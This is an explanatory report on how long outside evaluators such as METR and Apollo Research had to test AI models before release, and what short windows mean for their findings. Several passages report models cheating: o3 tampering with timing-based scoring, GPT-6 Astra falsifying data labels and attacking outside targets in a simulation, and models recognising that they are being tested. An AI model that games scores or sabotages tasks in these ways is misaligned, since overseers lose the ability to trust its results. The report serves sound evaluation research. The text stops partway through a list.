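# Evaluators' remarks on short testing windows as evidence about AI developers

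## Who tests AI models before release, and who uses what they say?

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Since 2023, some companies have also let outside organisations run tests before release. A few of these organisations have published how many days they had and what they could not examine, along with their results. People who grade AI companies on safety cite these remarks as signs that a company rushed a model's release. Whether a remark supports that charge depends on how the outside test was run, who ran it, and what period the remark covers.

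A developer is a company that trains and releases a model. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the model, such as a government institute, nonprofit or firm. A rater is a person or organisation that grades or ranks developers on their safety practices.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2025 the American nonprofit METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. METR's report includes a dated log of the work, so an outsider can follow the testing almost day by day.

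METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what an evaluator may say about non-public information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that even within METR, only the researchers directly involved in evaluating an unreleased model know the timeline or which developer it concerns, and they use codenames when they discuss it. The public therefore learns how long a test lasted only afterwards, if at all.

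On 4 November OpenAI let METR use an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training that may differ from the one customers later get. A day later METR received a connection that also showed the model's reasoning traces, the text it produces before answering. Evaluators usually work over such a connection to the developer's servers, sending prompts and reading the responses. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access and contrasts it with white-box access, which also lets an evaluator inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it.

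Outsiders cannot find out some things about a model by prompting it, such as whether training directly pressured it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR sent OpenAI a list of questions about such things on 5 November. OpenAI supplied a second checkpoint on 7 November and answered the most critical questions on 10 November.

METR already had a set of 170 test tasks, mostly in software, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person needs for it. The model attempts all of them, and METR fits a curve to the success rates to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

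Such a number means little unless the model has had a fair chance to do well. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR compared its scaffold with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and found that the model did worse with OpenAI's, but it could not run both on exactly the same tasks and called the finding preliminary.

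After a test, someone has to read the transcripts, because a model can pass a task by cheating. METR had another model screen 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and METR staff read those and judged 14 to be real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures cut the time horizon by about an hour. Staff and an automated monitor also searched 81 transcripts for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. They found none, though METR stressed that the sample was small.

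How evaluators interpret test runs can matter more than the runs themselves. When METR (2026) evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

On 11 November, near the end of the November evaluation, OpenAI told METR that the 7 November checkpoint was the final one. The next day it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. The results in METR's report date from after that notice, except those that clearly concern an early checkpoint. On 14 November METR sent a preliminary version of the report to OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication.

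The developer decides what to do with the findings. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement, but warned readers not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight that the public could rely on.

Two kinds of document then reach the public. The developer publishes a system card with the model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it regularly includes summaries of outside evaluations in its system cards. The evaluator publishes its own report, usually longer, as METR did in this case on 19 November. A remark about testing time can appear in either document, and it helps to know which, since the developer writes the system card.

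### The evaluators

METR studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) are on track to lose control of them. In the 2025 evaluation, it looked in particular for the ability to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold and the ability to survive as a "rogue" copy that acquires its own resources and evades shutdown. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. METR marks 12 as partnerships with developers. For the other three, METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen) without company involvement.

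Apollo Research tests mainly for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. SecureBio works on biological risks, and OpenAI names SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the outside benchmarks that supplement its own tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 it reported on tests covering cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of models' safeguards, and autonomous action. The trade association techUK (2024) noted that the institute did not intend its evaluations to certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe", and that it would keep its methods confidential and publish only selected results.

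Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. CAISI focuses on national security. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), developers frequently give it models with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

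Outside experts also contribute without running independent tests. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, it did its own fine-tuning to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with the model. It then asked outside assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks. For GPT-5, it had specialists try their own biological scenarios and score how much the model helped. Days of access to a checkpoint are a poor measure of such work, and the remarks about short testing windows come from independent tests.

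### A mostly voluntary practice

Developers have mostly invited evaluators by choice, and Charnock and colleagues point out that companies often undertake outside assessments that no law requires. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026, while those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda. The nearest thing to a fixed standard for testing time is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which applies to the developers that sign it and under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations.

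Early testing arrangements were less formal than many people assumed. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, disputed the belief that METR had standing access to unreleased models. According to the post, METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. METR's own list of published reports is consistent with this, as it has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024, though it would not show unpublished work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement from METR's website that describes the early work as pilots of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures".

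Access has grown since then, and in 2026 the debate turned to what evaluators should see besides the finished model. Until recently they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo objects that some of the gravest risks may arise earlier, while a developer is already using the model internally. In September 2026 leading developers promised, again voluntarily, to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the step but argued that it fell short of the promise.

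Because developers can decline outside testing, a remark about a short window can only ever concern a developer that let an evaluator in.

### Why raters want outside testimony

The best-known rater is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that publishes an index of developers' safety practices. Raters work largely from what developers publish about themselves, including safety policies, system cards and answers to questionnaires. A developer chooses which results to report and how to describe them, and raters have few ways to check. Even an evaluator with privileged access relies on the developer's word for much of its information. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a table of assurances from OpenAI, which METR notes it did not verify. One was that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results.

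Charnock and colleagues argue that stable outside access raises trust because external reviewers have no clear conflict of interest and developers cannot pick out their best runs for publication. A remark about time also appeals to raters because it describes how the developer behaved and comes from someone who was dealing with the developer at the time. But although an evaluator knows its own window, it usually does not know how long the developer's staff had been testing the same model or what they had found.

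### Four ways to count the days

Remarks about time are easy to misread because "we had a week" can refer to at least four different periods. In an invented example, a developer gives an evaluator access to an early checkpoint on Monday 2 March. The connection fails from Tuesday to Thursday. Testing resumes on Friday 6 March and continues until Wednesday 11 March, when the developer withdraws the checkpoint. The evaluator then has nothing to test for two weekdays, until the final checkpoint arrives on Monday 16 March. The evaluator tests it through Friday 20 March and sends its findings on Monday 23 March. The developer releases the model on Wednesday 25 March.

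| Measure | What it covers | In the invented calendar | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing window | Calendar time from first access to the end of pre-release testing | 2 to 20 March, or 15 business days | How much the evaluator could plan and prepare |
| Working time | The part of the window in which the evaluator could actually test | 10 business days | How many tests it could run, repeat and read through |
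| Time with the final checkpoint | Testing time on the version that the developer released | 5 business days | Whether the results describe the released model |
| Time from findings to release | The gap between the evaluator's findings and the release | 2 days | Whether the developer could act on the findings |

In this case, an evaluator could truthfully report either three weeks of access or one week with the released model. If a rater used the first figure for one developer and the second for another, the two figures would measure different things. A long period on one measure also doesn't make up for a short one on another. Three months of testing an early checkpoint reveals little about a fault that later training introduced, and a thorough report that arrives just before release may change nothing.

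Real calendars are harder to interpret than this one. METR described its November 2025 evaluation as taking two weeks, but according to its log, ten days passed between first access and the draft for OpenAI. Before that draft, METR had the final checkpoint for seven days counting from its arrival, three from when OpenAI called it final, or two from the notice about the bug.

A release is rushed if the developer kept to its date despite having reason to think that safety testing was incomplete. None of the four periods measures this by itself, because it depends on what the developer knew as well as on the calendar. Suppose that the evaluator in the example wrote on 23 March that it had not finished its tests for help with cyber attacks, and the developer still released the model two days later. The release would count as rushed unless the developer's own staff had already tested adequately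 for that risk. If the evaluator had finished everything it planned to do, the same two days would be weak evidence that the release was rushed.

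## What have evaluators said about the time and access they were given?

Few evaluators have published how long they had to test a model, and most of the published figures concern OpenAI. In some cases the evaluator gave only dates or a duration. In others, it also said the time was short or listed things it could not see.

### o1-preview and GPT-4.5

On 12 September 2024 METR published a preliminary evaluation of o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. METR found that the models did no better than the best public model it had tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". An upper bound is a level that a model's capability does not exceed. A developer needs one before it rules out a danger, and a low score establishes one only if the evaluator has tried hard to raise the score.

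METR reportedly got access to one of the two models on 28 August and the other on 3 September, and its access to both ended on 9 September, which would mean 12 days with the first and six with the second. In February 2025, it reportedly had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. The Decoder reported that a former technical employee called testing on checkpoints bad practice, and that OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

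### o3 and o4-mini

In its April 2025 report on the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, METR wrote, "This evaluation was conducted in a relatively short time." TechCrunch quoted the passage in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR added that it had "only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds" and that more elicitation could probably produce higher scores.

The passage is a weaker complaint about OpenAI than the headline suggests. In it, METR does not claim to have asked for more time or to have told OpenAI that its tests were incomplete. It also does not separate the effect of the short testing window from that of its own choices. A better scaffold takes time to build, so a longer window might have helped, but the work also depends on how many people an evaluator can spare and what software it already has. METR also wrote that testing a model's capabilities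 before release is not enough to manage risk alone, which would still be true with a much longer window.

It is also unclear how long METR had. METR's report gives three weeks, while OpenAI wrote in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work "spanned 15 days". The two figures may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. METR may also have counted from its first access to the release, and OpenAI only from the start to the end of testing. If OpenAI meant 15 consecutive calendar days, the other six days went to something other than testing, such as writing the report or waiting for approval. OpenAI did not specify whether it meant working days or calendar days.

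On any of these readings, METR had less time than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, though the final code appeared after o3's release and so did not apply at the time.

Which version METR tested may matter more than the missing six days. In the system card's general description of outside testing, OpenAI says that assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but in the part about METR it mentions only "earlier checkpoints". So the public record gives METR's total testing time but not its time with the version that customers received, which may have been zero.

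METR still estimated a 50% time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. It also found o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1% of all task attempts. In one task, which was to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. One method was to replace the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short running time. METR could not have found this from scores alone, so it had time to read closely at least some of what the model did.

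Another of METR's difficulties was access. According to OpenAI's summary, METR saw no sign in o3's outputs that the model was deliberately underperforming, but such behaviour would not necessarily be detectable there. Finding it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning, so two more weeks with the same outputs would have helped little.

OpenAI's summary omits METR's comment about the short time and the simple scaffolds. It includes METR's more general view that tests on a fully trained model support only limited assurances about safety, and it mentions the need to account for "known elicitation gaps". Someone who read only the system card would learn that METR's work took 15 days, but not that METR considered this short.

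The card also shows how rarely even the length of testing is reported. Besides METR, OpenAI named four outside evaluators with early access to the models: the American and British government institutes, Apollo Research, and Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested the models' ability to carry out cyber attacks. o3 solved 23 of Pattern Labs' 36 challenges but none of the four hardest, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI did not state how long any of the four had, so METR's 15 days can't be compared with the time other evaluators had to test the same models.

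### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR received access to GPT-5 on about 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release on 7 August. That is longer than any of the earlier windows. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, mentioned in an online comment, apparently about this evaluation, that METR had shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August. If so, METR had about 22 days before the interim report, and OpenAI had six days to act on it before the release.

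METR also had more information about GPT-5 than it had about o3. In its summer 2025 progress report, METR (2025) wrote that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a new checklist of assurances made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. These gains came from the added information, and it is hard to say how much the extra days contributed.

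METR described its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 as taking place "over two weeks". The previous section traced that schedule, including the late notice of a bug, which left two days before METR sent OpenAI a draft. METR didn't call the time short, so a rater searching the report for complaints would find none, but its dated log is better evidence about the schedule than the general remark about o3.

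METR is more open in the report about gaps in its work. Part of the small sample of reasoning it checked came from an early checkpoint, and it hoped to cover all its main test runs in future evaluations. The connection that displayed the reasoning came "without zero data retention", so METR had no guarantee against OpenAI keeping copies of what METR sent. METR did not say whether it held back any tests as a result.

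METR also left out the risk that a model might sabotage work inside the company that built it, though it had assessed this risk for GPT-5. It explained that a convincing assessment might require much deeper engagement with the developer. Again, the kind of cooperation available limited the evaluation as much as the number of days did.

Some of METR's time with the early checkpoint was useful for its final results. METR read failed attempts by an earlier version and found seven faulty test tasks, some with ambiguous instructions, for instance. Excluding those tasks raised its estimate of the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Days with an early checkpoint therefore have some value when comparing testing windows, since an evaluator can use an unfinished model to fix its tests even if it has to run them again later.

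When METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it did not state how long it had to test the model. It did list the access it received, which was more extensive than in earlier evaluations. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, instructions for setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks.

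METR still did not get a number it trusted from the evaluation, because the model cheated so often. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. METR did not mention a lack of time, and without dates outsiders cannot tell whether a longer window would have let it design tasks that were harder to cheat on.

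METR was also concerned that future models might show fewer signs of bad behaviour because they had learned to avoid detection. No ordinary test before release could settle whether this had happened. METR wrote that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check.

SecureBio reportedly tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks from 2 to 9 April 2026. That is about a week, close to the time METR reportedly had for GPT-4.5 more than a year earlier.

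### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it as its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its risk framework. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the shortest testing window on record for an OpenAI model. Apollo Research had three days in total, and for two of them it had a fast connection to a checkpoint that displayed the model's reasoning. OpenAI described the version Apollo tested as near-final and representative.

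Apollo had three days to test whether Astra would deceive people or sabotage work in six simulated settings, which was enough time for at least 30,000 runs. In one setting, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 control runs, in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

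Apollo believed that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", because of the model's awareness of being tested and what OpenAI's text calls the "limited evaluation window". Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

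Apollo's statement is stronger than METR's remark about o3, because METR warned that its scores might be too low, while Apollo warned readers not to draw much from its main result in either direction. But Apollo gave two reasons and did not say how much each mattered. More time alone would not stop a model from recognising tests. It might let an evaluator build tests that are harder to recognise, since Charnock and colleagues list designing tests for a particular model as a benefit of a longer window.

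Apollo had never had access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra was replacing, so it could not compare how often the two were aware of being tested. Instead, it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5, whose rate of test awareness was 27.7% at the same high setting.

The same chapter covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute but gives no figure for how long they took. The institute built a new simulation in which Astra faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge and appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, for example by trying to insert malicious code into public software projects. No real systems were involved. The behaviour occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

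Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's behavior. The institute was still running experiments to find out when OpenAI published the card. That fact is more informative about what was unfinished at release than many of the published durations, but a search for evaluators who mentioned a short testing window would miss it.

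### Apollo Research's own reports

The phrase about a limited window appears in the Astra card, which OpenAI wrote. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research's own account of testing an earlier model, does not mention testing time or limited access. The section on Apollo in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini does not mention time either. For OpenAI's models, claims about what Apollo said about testing time therefore rest on what OpenAI reported in the Astra card.

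The GPT-5 post shows that Apollo changed its analysis after the system card appeared. Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception in one test setting, and the rate of covert actions there fell from 57% to 2.1%. It also improved its prompts for detecting awareness of being tested. In the system card, Apollo had reported that GPT-5 was less likely to act covertly in samples where it showed such awareness. The new analysis found that differences between the test settings explained this pattern, and Apollo no longer considered it clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved well because it knew it was being tested.

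Apollo did not blame the earlier version on a lack of time, and researchers revise their analyses for many reasons. But the revision changed Apollo's interpretation of one finding after the release that the finding was meant to inform. An evaluation can therefore be unfinished at release even if the evaluator doesn't complain about the schedule.

### Anthropic and Google

The reported testing windows for Anthropic's models are no longer than those for OpenAI's. Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic, note that Apollo and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR reportedly did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. The UK institute reportedly had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo decided not to assess formally.

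METR has published a report on Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026. METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, so it is hard to follow its access to Anthropic's models over time. The list does allow at least a rough comparison across several generations of OpenAI's models.

Charnock and colleagues cite Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers for which outside evaluations have become part of assessing risks before release. But METR lists no report on any of Google's Gemini models, so there is no counterpart to its statements about o3 or GPT-5. The testing window could have been three days or three months, so the lack of a figure is not evidence that Google gave evaluators enough time.

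The table below covers the statements that can be traced to a named document. It leaves out the windows described above only as reported.

| Model | Evaluator | Window | What was missing | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | METR | Not stated in METR's summary | A confident upper limit on capabilities | "could not confidently upper-bound" | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | Three weeks (METR) or 15 days (OpenAI) | More advanced scaffolds; no stated time with the final version | "relatively short time" | METR, quoted by TechCrunch; OpenAI |
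| GPT-5 | METR | First access four weeks before release | Alignment and misuse were outside METR's scope | "four weeks prior to its release" | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and UK AISI | Under a week | Not stated | "less than a week" | Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | A like-for-like comparison of scaffolds; reasoning from most of the main runs | "over two weeks" | METR |
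| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | A reliable time horizon, because of cheating | None about time | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Three days, two of them with visible reasoning | Reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison | "limited evaluation window" | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Not stated in the alignment chapter | Follow-up on whether the simulation affected behaviour | "currently performing follow-up experiments" | OpenAI |

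The figures in the table come from different evaluators running different tests, so the drop from four weeks at the top to three days at the bottom may not reflect a real decline. METR needs models to attempt long software tasks and then checks the results for cheating, while Apollo can run a short simulated scenario thousands of times. Repeated figures from the same evaluator, counted in the same way, would show whether windows had shortened. METR's figures come closest, but they end with two weeks in November 2025 because it published no window for GPT-5.6 Sol.

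The evaluators' descriptions of their testing windows do not correspond to the windows' lengths. METR called its time with o3 relatively short but made no such comment about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had for about two weeks. If the reported dates are right, METR had less time with o1-preview and GPT-4.5 than with o3. TechCrunch treated the o3 remark as a comparison with earlier models, which is hard to reconcile with those dates.

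One explanation is that evaluators judge their time against the work they want to do. METR was checking whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a small step beyond GPT-5, which it had already examined at length. When it evaluated o3, it was using a recently developed method and found capabilities above its projections from earlier trends. Two weeks could be comfortable for the first evaluation and tight for the second. METR has not confirmed this, but it is a reason to be careful with words like "short" when nobody has said what work the time was too short for.

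Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators still get days rather than weeks, though they acknowledge that some recent evaluations had longer. They add that developers have to assign staff to oversee the work, which may also interfere with a release schedule. The record above supports their general description, and METR's access to GPT-5 is the clearest exception.

### Whose testing the public hears about

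Even when a developer gives an evaluator access, the public learns that the testing window was short only if one of them publishes something about the timing. The public record therefore contains the most information about the more open developers.

The 12 reports marked as partnerships on METR's list cover only two developers. Nine cover OpenAI's models and five cover Anthropic's, including two that cover both. METR also names xAI, the maker of the Grok models, as a company that has provided access and free use of its models, but the list contains no report on a Grok model. The public therefore knows that xAI gave METR some access, but can't learn from a METR report how long it lasted or what was missing.

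Another gap is that evaluators won't complain about a short testing window if the developer gave them no access before release. METR's three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models, for which it had no help from the companies, illustrate this. Charnock and colleagues' scale of testing times puts no access before release at the bottom, followed by less than a week, and extends to more than 20 business days.

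Even for the most cooperative developers, the record depends on what people chose to write. METR's list includes nothing on GPT-6 Astra, but METR spent August to October 2026 on a separate risk assessment exercise, so the absence may reflect its own priorities. Government institutes have tested many models but published little about their schedules. Contracts can restrict what private evaluators disclose, and developers' answers to surveys about access give only their side.

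A simple tally of complaints would make OpenAI look worst, largely because METR has written about its models so often and because OpenAI itself disclosed Apollo's three-day testing window. Google and xAI would have almost no complaints against them. A developer could improve its position by giving evaluators more time, but inviting fewer evaluators or leaving the dates out of its system cards would work just as well.

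## How much does a short window weaken an evaluation?

A short testing window mainly weakens an evaluator's evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model does something dangerous on the second day of testing, the evaluator only needs to check that the result is real. If the model keeps failing, the evaluator has to work out whether it lacks the ability or whether something in the test is holding it back, which can take weeks.

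### What evaluators do with more time

An evaluator can run its existing tests as soon as it has access, and most of the slow work comes afterwards. Staff read the failed attempts for what METR calls spurious failures, which are caused by a fault such as a crashed tool rather than a lack of ability. They fix the faults, adapt the scaffold to the model and run the tests again, which often exposes new problems. They also read successful attempts for signs of cheating and design new experiments to investigate anything odd. If the developer sends a later checkpoint, they have to repeat at least some of this work.

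The work therefore comes in rounds. Suppose a set of tasks takes the model a night, and staff need the next day to read the results and make corrections. Three days allow about three rounds, and 20 business days allow about 20. More computing power would allow more attempts each night but no extra rounds.

In their paper on outside access, Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. Evaluators can still use basic prompting, public benchmarks and other existing tools, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the particular model or rerun tests that failed.

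The paper assumes a fixed number of staff, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. An evaluator that put twice as many people on a model might make up for some of the lost time. The description comes from published reports and discussions with experts. Nobody gave evaluators different amounts of time with the same model and compared the results, so the paper cannot show how much a given number of extra days would change a finding.

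METR reportedly gave three reasons why it could not put a confident upper bound on the abilities of o1-preview and o1-mini during the time it had access. The models reasoned and planned well, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The last two reasons concern unfinished elicitation. METR had run its tasks, but the scores were still rising when it had to stop, so it couldn't tell where they would level off.

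Scores that are still rising when testing ends are a better sign of inadequate time than the number of days. An evaluator whose last three rounds of improvements did not raise scores has some reason to think it is near the model's limit. Another evaluator with twice as long might still be finding large gains on the last day.

A short window weakens automated work less than other work. Apollo Research completed at least 30,000 runs in its three days with GPT-6 Astra. METR likewise produced its main results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after OpenAI's late warning of a possible bug.

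Rate limits can make even repeating a test difficult, however. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share one rate-limited connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage caps. An evaluator with a week of access may therefore be able to run only a fraction of the tests that would otherwise fit in a week.

Evaluators can do some of the work before they get access. METR already had its 170 tasks when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But as models improve, old tests become too easy, and replacing them can take money as well as time, so a longer testing window would not always be enough. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious software flaws that nobody had made public.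 Canal said that doing this responsibly meant buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

### What ten failures prove

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times to break into a test computer, and the model fails every time. The model might be incapable of the task, or it might succeed occasionally but not have done so in these ten attempts. A short calculation gives the highest success rate that is reasonably compatible with ten failures.

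Let p be the model's true success rate and n the number of independent attempts. The chance of failing every time is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten attempts, p is about 26%. A model with that success rate would fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 20. A higher success rate would make ten straight failures less likely.

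| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A malicious user may also be able to try more than once. If each attempt has a 26% chance of success, someone who tries ten times would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. At 3%, 100 attempts would give about the same chance. Failed tests are therefore reassuring only if the evaluator made many more attempts than an attacker could, or if each failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker, such as getting caught.

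An evaluator with enough computing power can make 1,000 attempts in a day, so a short window would be a minor problem if only the number of attempts mattered. But the calculation gives an upper bound only for the model with the prompt and scaffold the evaluator used.

Suppose the scaffold in the example has a fault that cuts off the model's work just before the last step of the break-in. The model will fail every time, however capable it is. After 1,000 attempts, the evaluator could report a success rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Then someone spends an afternoon reading the transcripts, finds the fault and fixes it, and the model succeeds in four of the next ten attempts. The earlier estimate was precise, but it applied only to the faulty setup, so the afternoon of reading did more to reveal the model's ability than the 1,000 attempts did.

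Poor elicitation has the same effect as a fault. If the model needs a particular tool, a better prompt or more time to think, repeating the test without those things will not reveal what it can do with them. After release, users have far longer to discover such improvements than any evaluator had.

Information from the developer can replace some of this search. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that METR had not missed any elicitation techniques and that the model was not especially likely to hide its abilities. If such assurances are true, they might save an evaluator days of trial and error. The evaluator's upper bound then depends on the developer's honesty and on how hard its staff tried to elicit the model's abilities.

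### Finding a danger and finding none

One real success is enough to show that a model can do something. If the model breaks into the test computer once in ten attempts, the same kind of calculation gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.5% on its success rate. That is only a rough estimate of how often the model succeeds, but later failures wouldn't change the finding that it can. A longer window would mostly help the evaluator measure how reliably the model succeeds and find out what else it can do.

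Evaluators can also report dangers that don't exist. A model may cheat on a task it couldn't otherwise solve, and an evaluator without time to read the transcripts may believe the score. METR also warns that evaluators who wrongly dismiss real failures as spurious will overestimate the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time and resources could reduce such errors. But an evaluator can check a handful of successes fairly quickly, whereas ruling out an ability takes longer because it requires considering every reasonable way to elicit it.

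If an evaluator had only a week to test, a rater should read "we found no danger" as closer to "we found no danger that shows up within a week". The strength of that evidence depends on how much elicitation the evaluator managed to do. A finding of danger may be solid even after so short a test.

The same applies to tests of whether a model behaves badly by choice. Sabotage in a simulation is definite evidence of how the model behaves there, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. This is one reason Apollo concluded so little from Astra's low rates of misbehaviour.

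Government institutes often state such limits routinely. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they called their findings preliminary and a "partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). (US AISI was later renamed CAISI.) Charnock and colleagues cite this evaluation to support the view that longer windows could produce clearer conclusions. But the institutes were also cautious for other reasons, including that their methods were still changing quickly and their tests did not cover some risks, so the word "preliminary" does not by itself mean they were complaining about the schedule.

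### The EU's 20 business days

The closest thing to an official standard for testing time is Appendix 3.4 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted. Developers that sign the code promise to give evaluation teams time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The right amount depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. As an example, the code describes "a period of at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods.

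The systemic risks in the example are large-scale risks from the most capable models. Signatories must always assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and large-scale manipulation.

The time rule applies to the developer's own evaluation teams as well as to outsiders, so a rater who checks only how long METR or Apollo had misses how long the internal teams had. The rule covers the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market, but not the lighter tests it runs during development.

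The 20 days include design and analysis, so they are closer to a testing window than to working time. The appendix does not specify how many of those days an evaluator should have with the final version. This matters because, as Charnock and colleagues note, a model may change significantly over such a period.

The appendix also requires resources other than time. Teams should get enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower a model's scores. A separate appendix on elicitation requires testers to be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model. A developer that gave an evaluator 20 business days but a tightly capped connection might match the appendix's example for time and still fail the other requirements.

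Signatories can do without outside evaluators in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already counts as a safe reference. It must score no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no change that would materially increase the risk.
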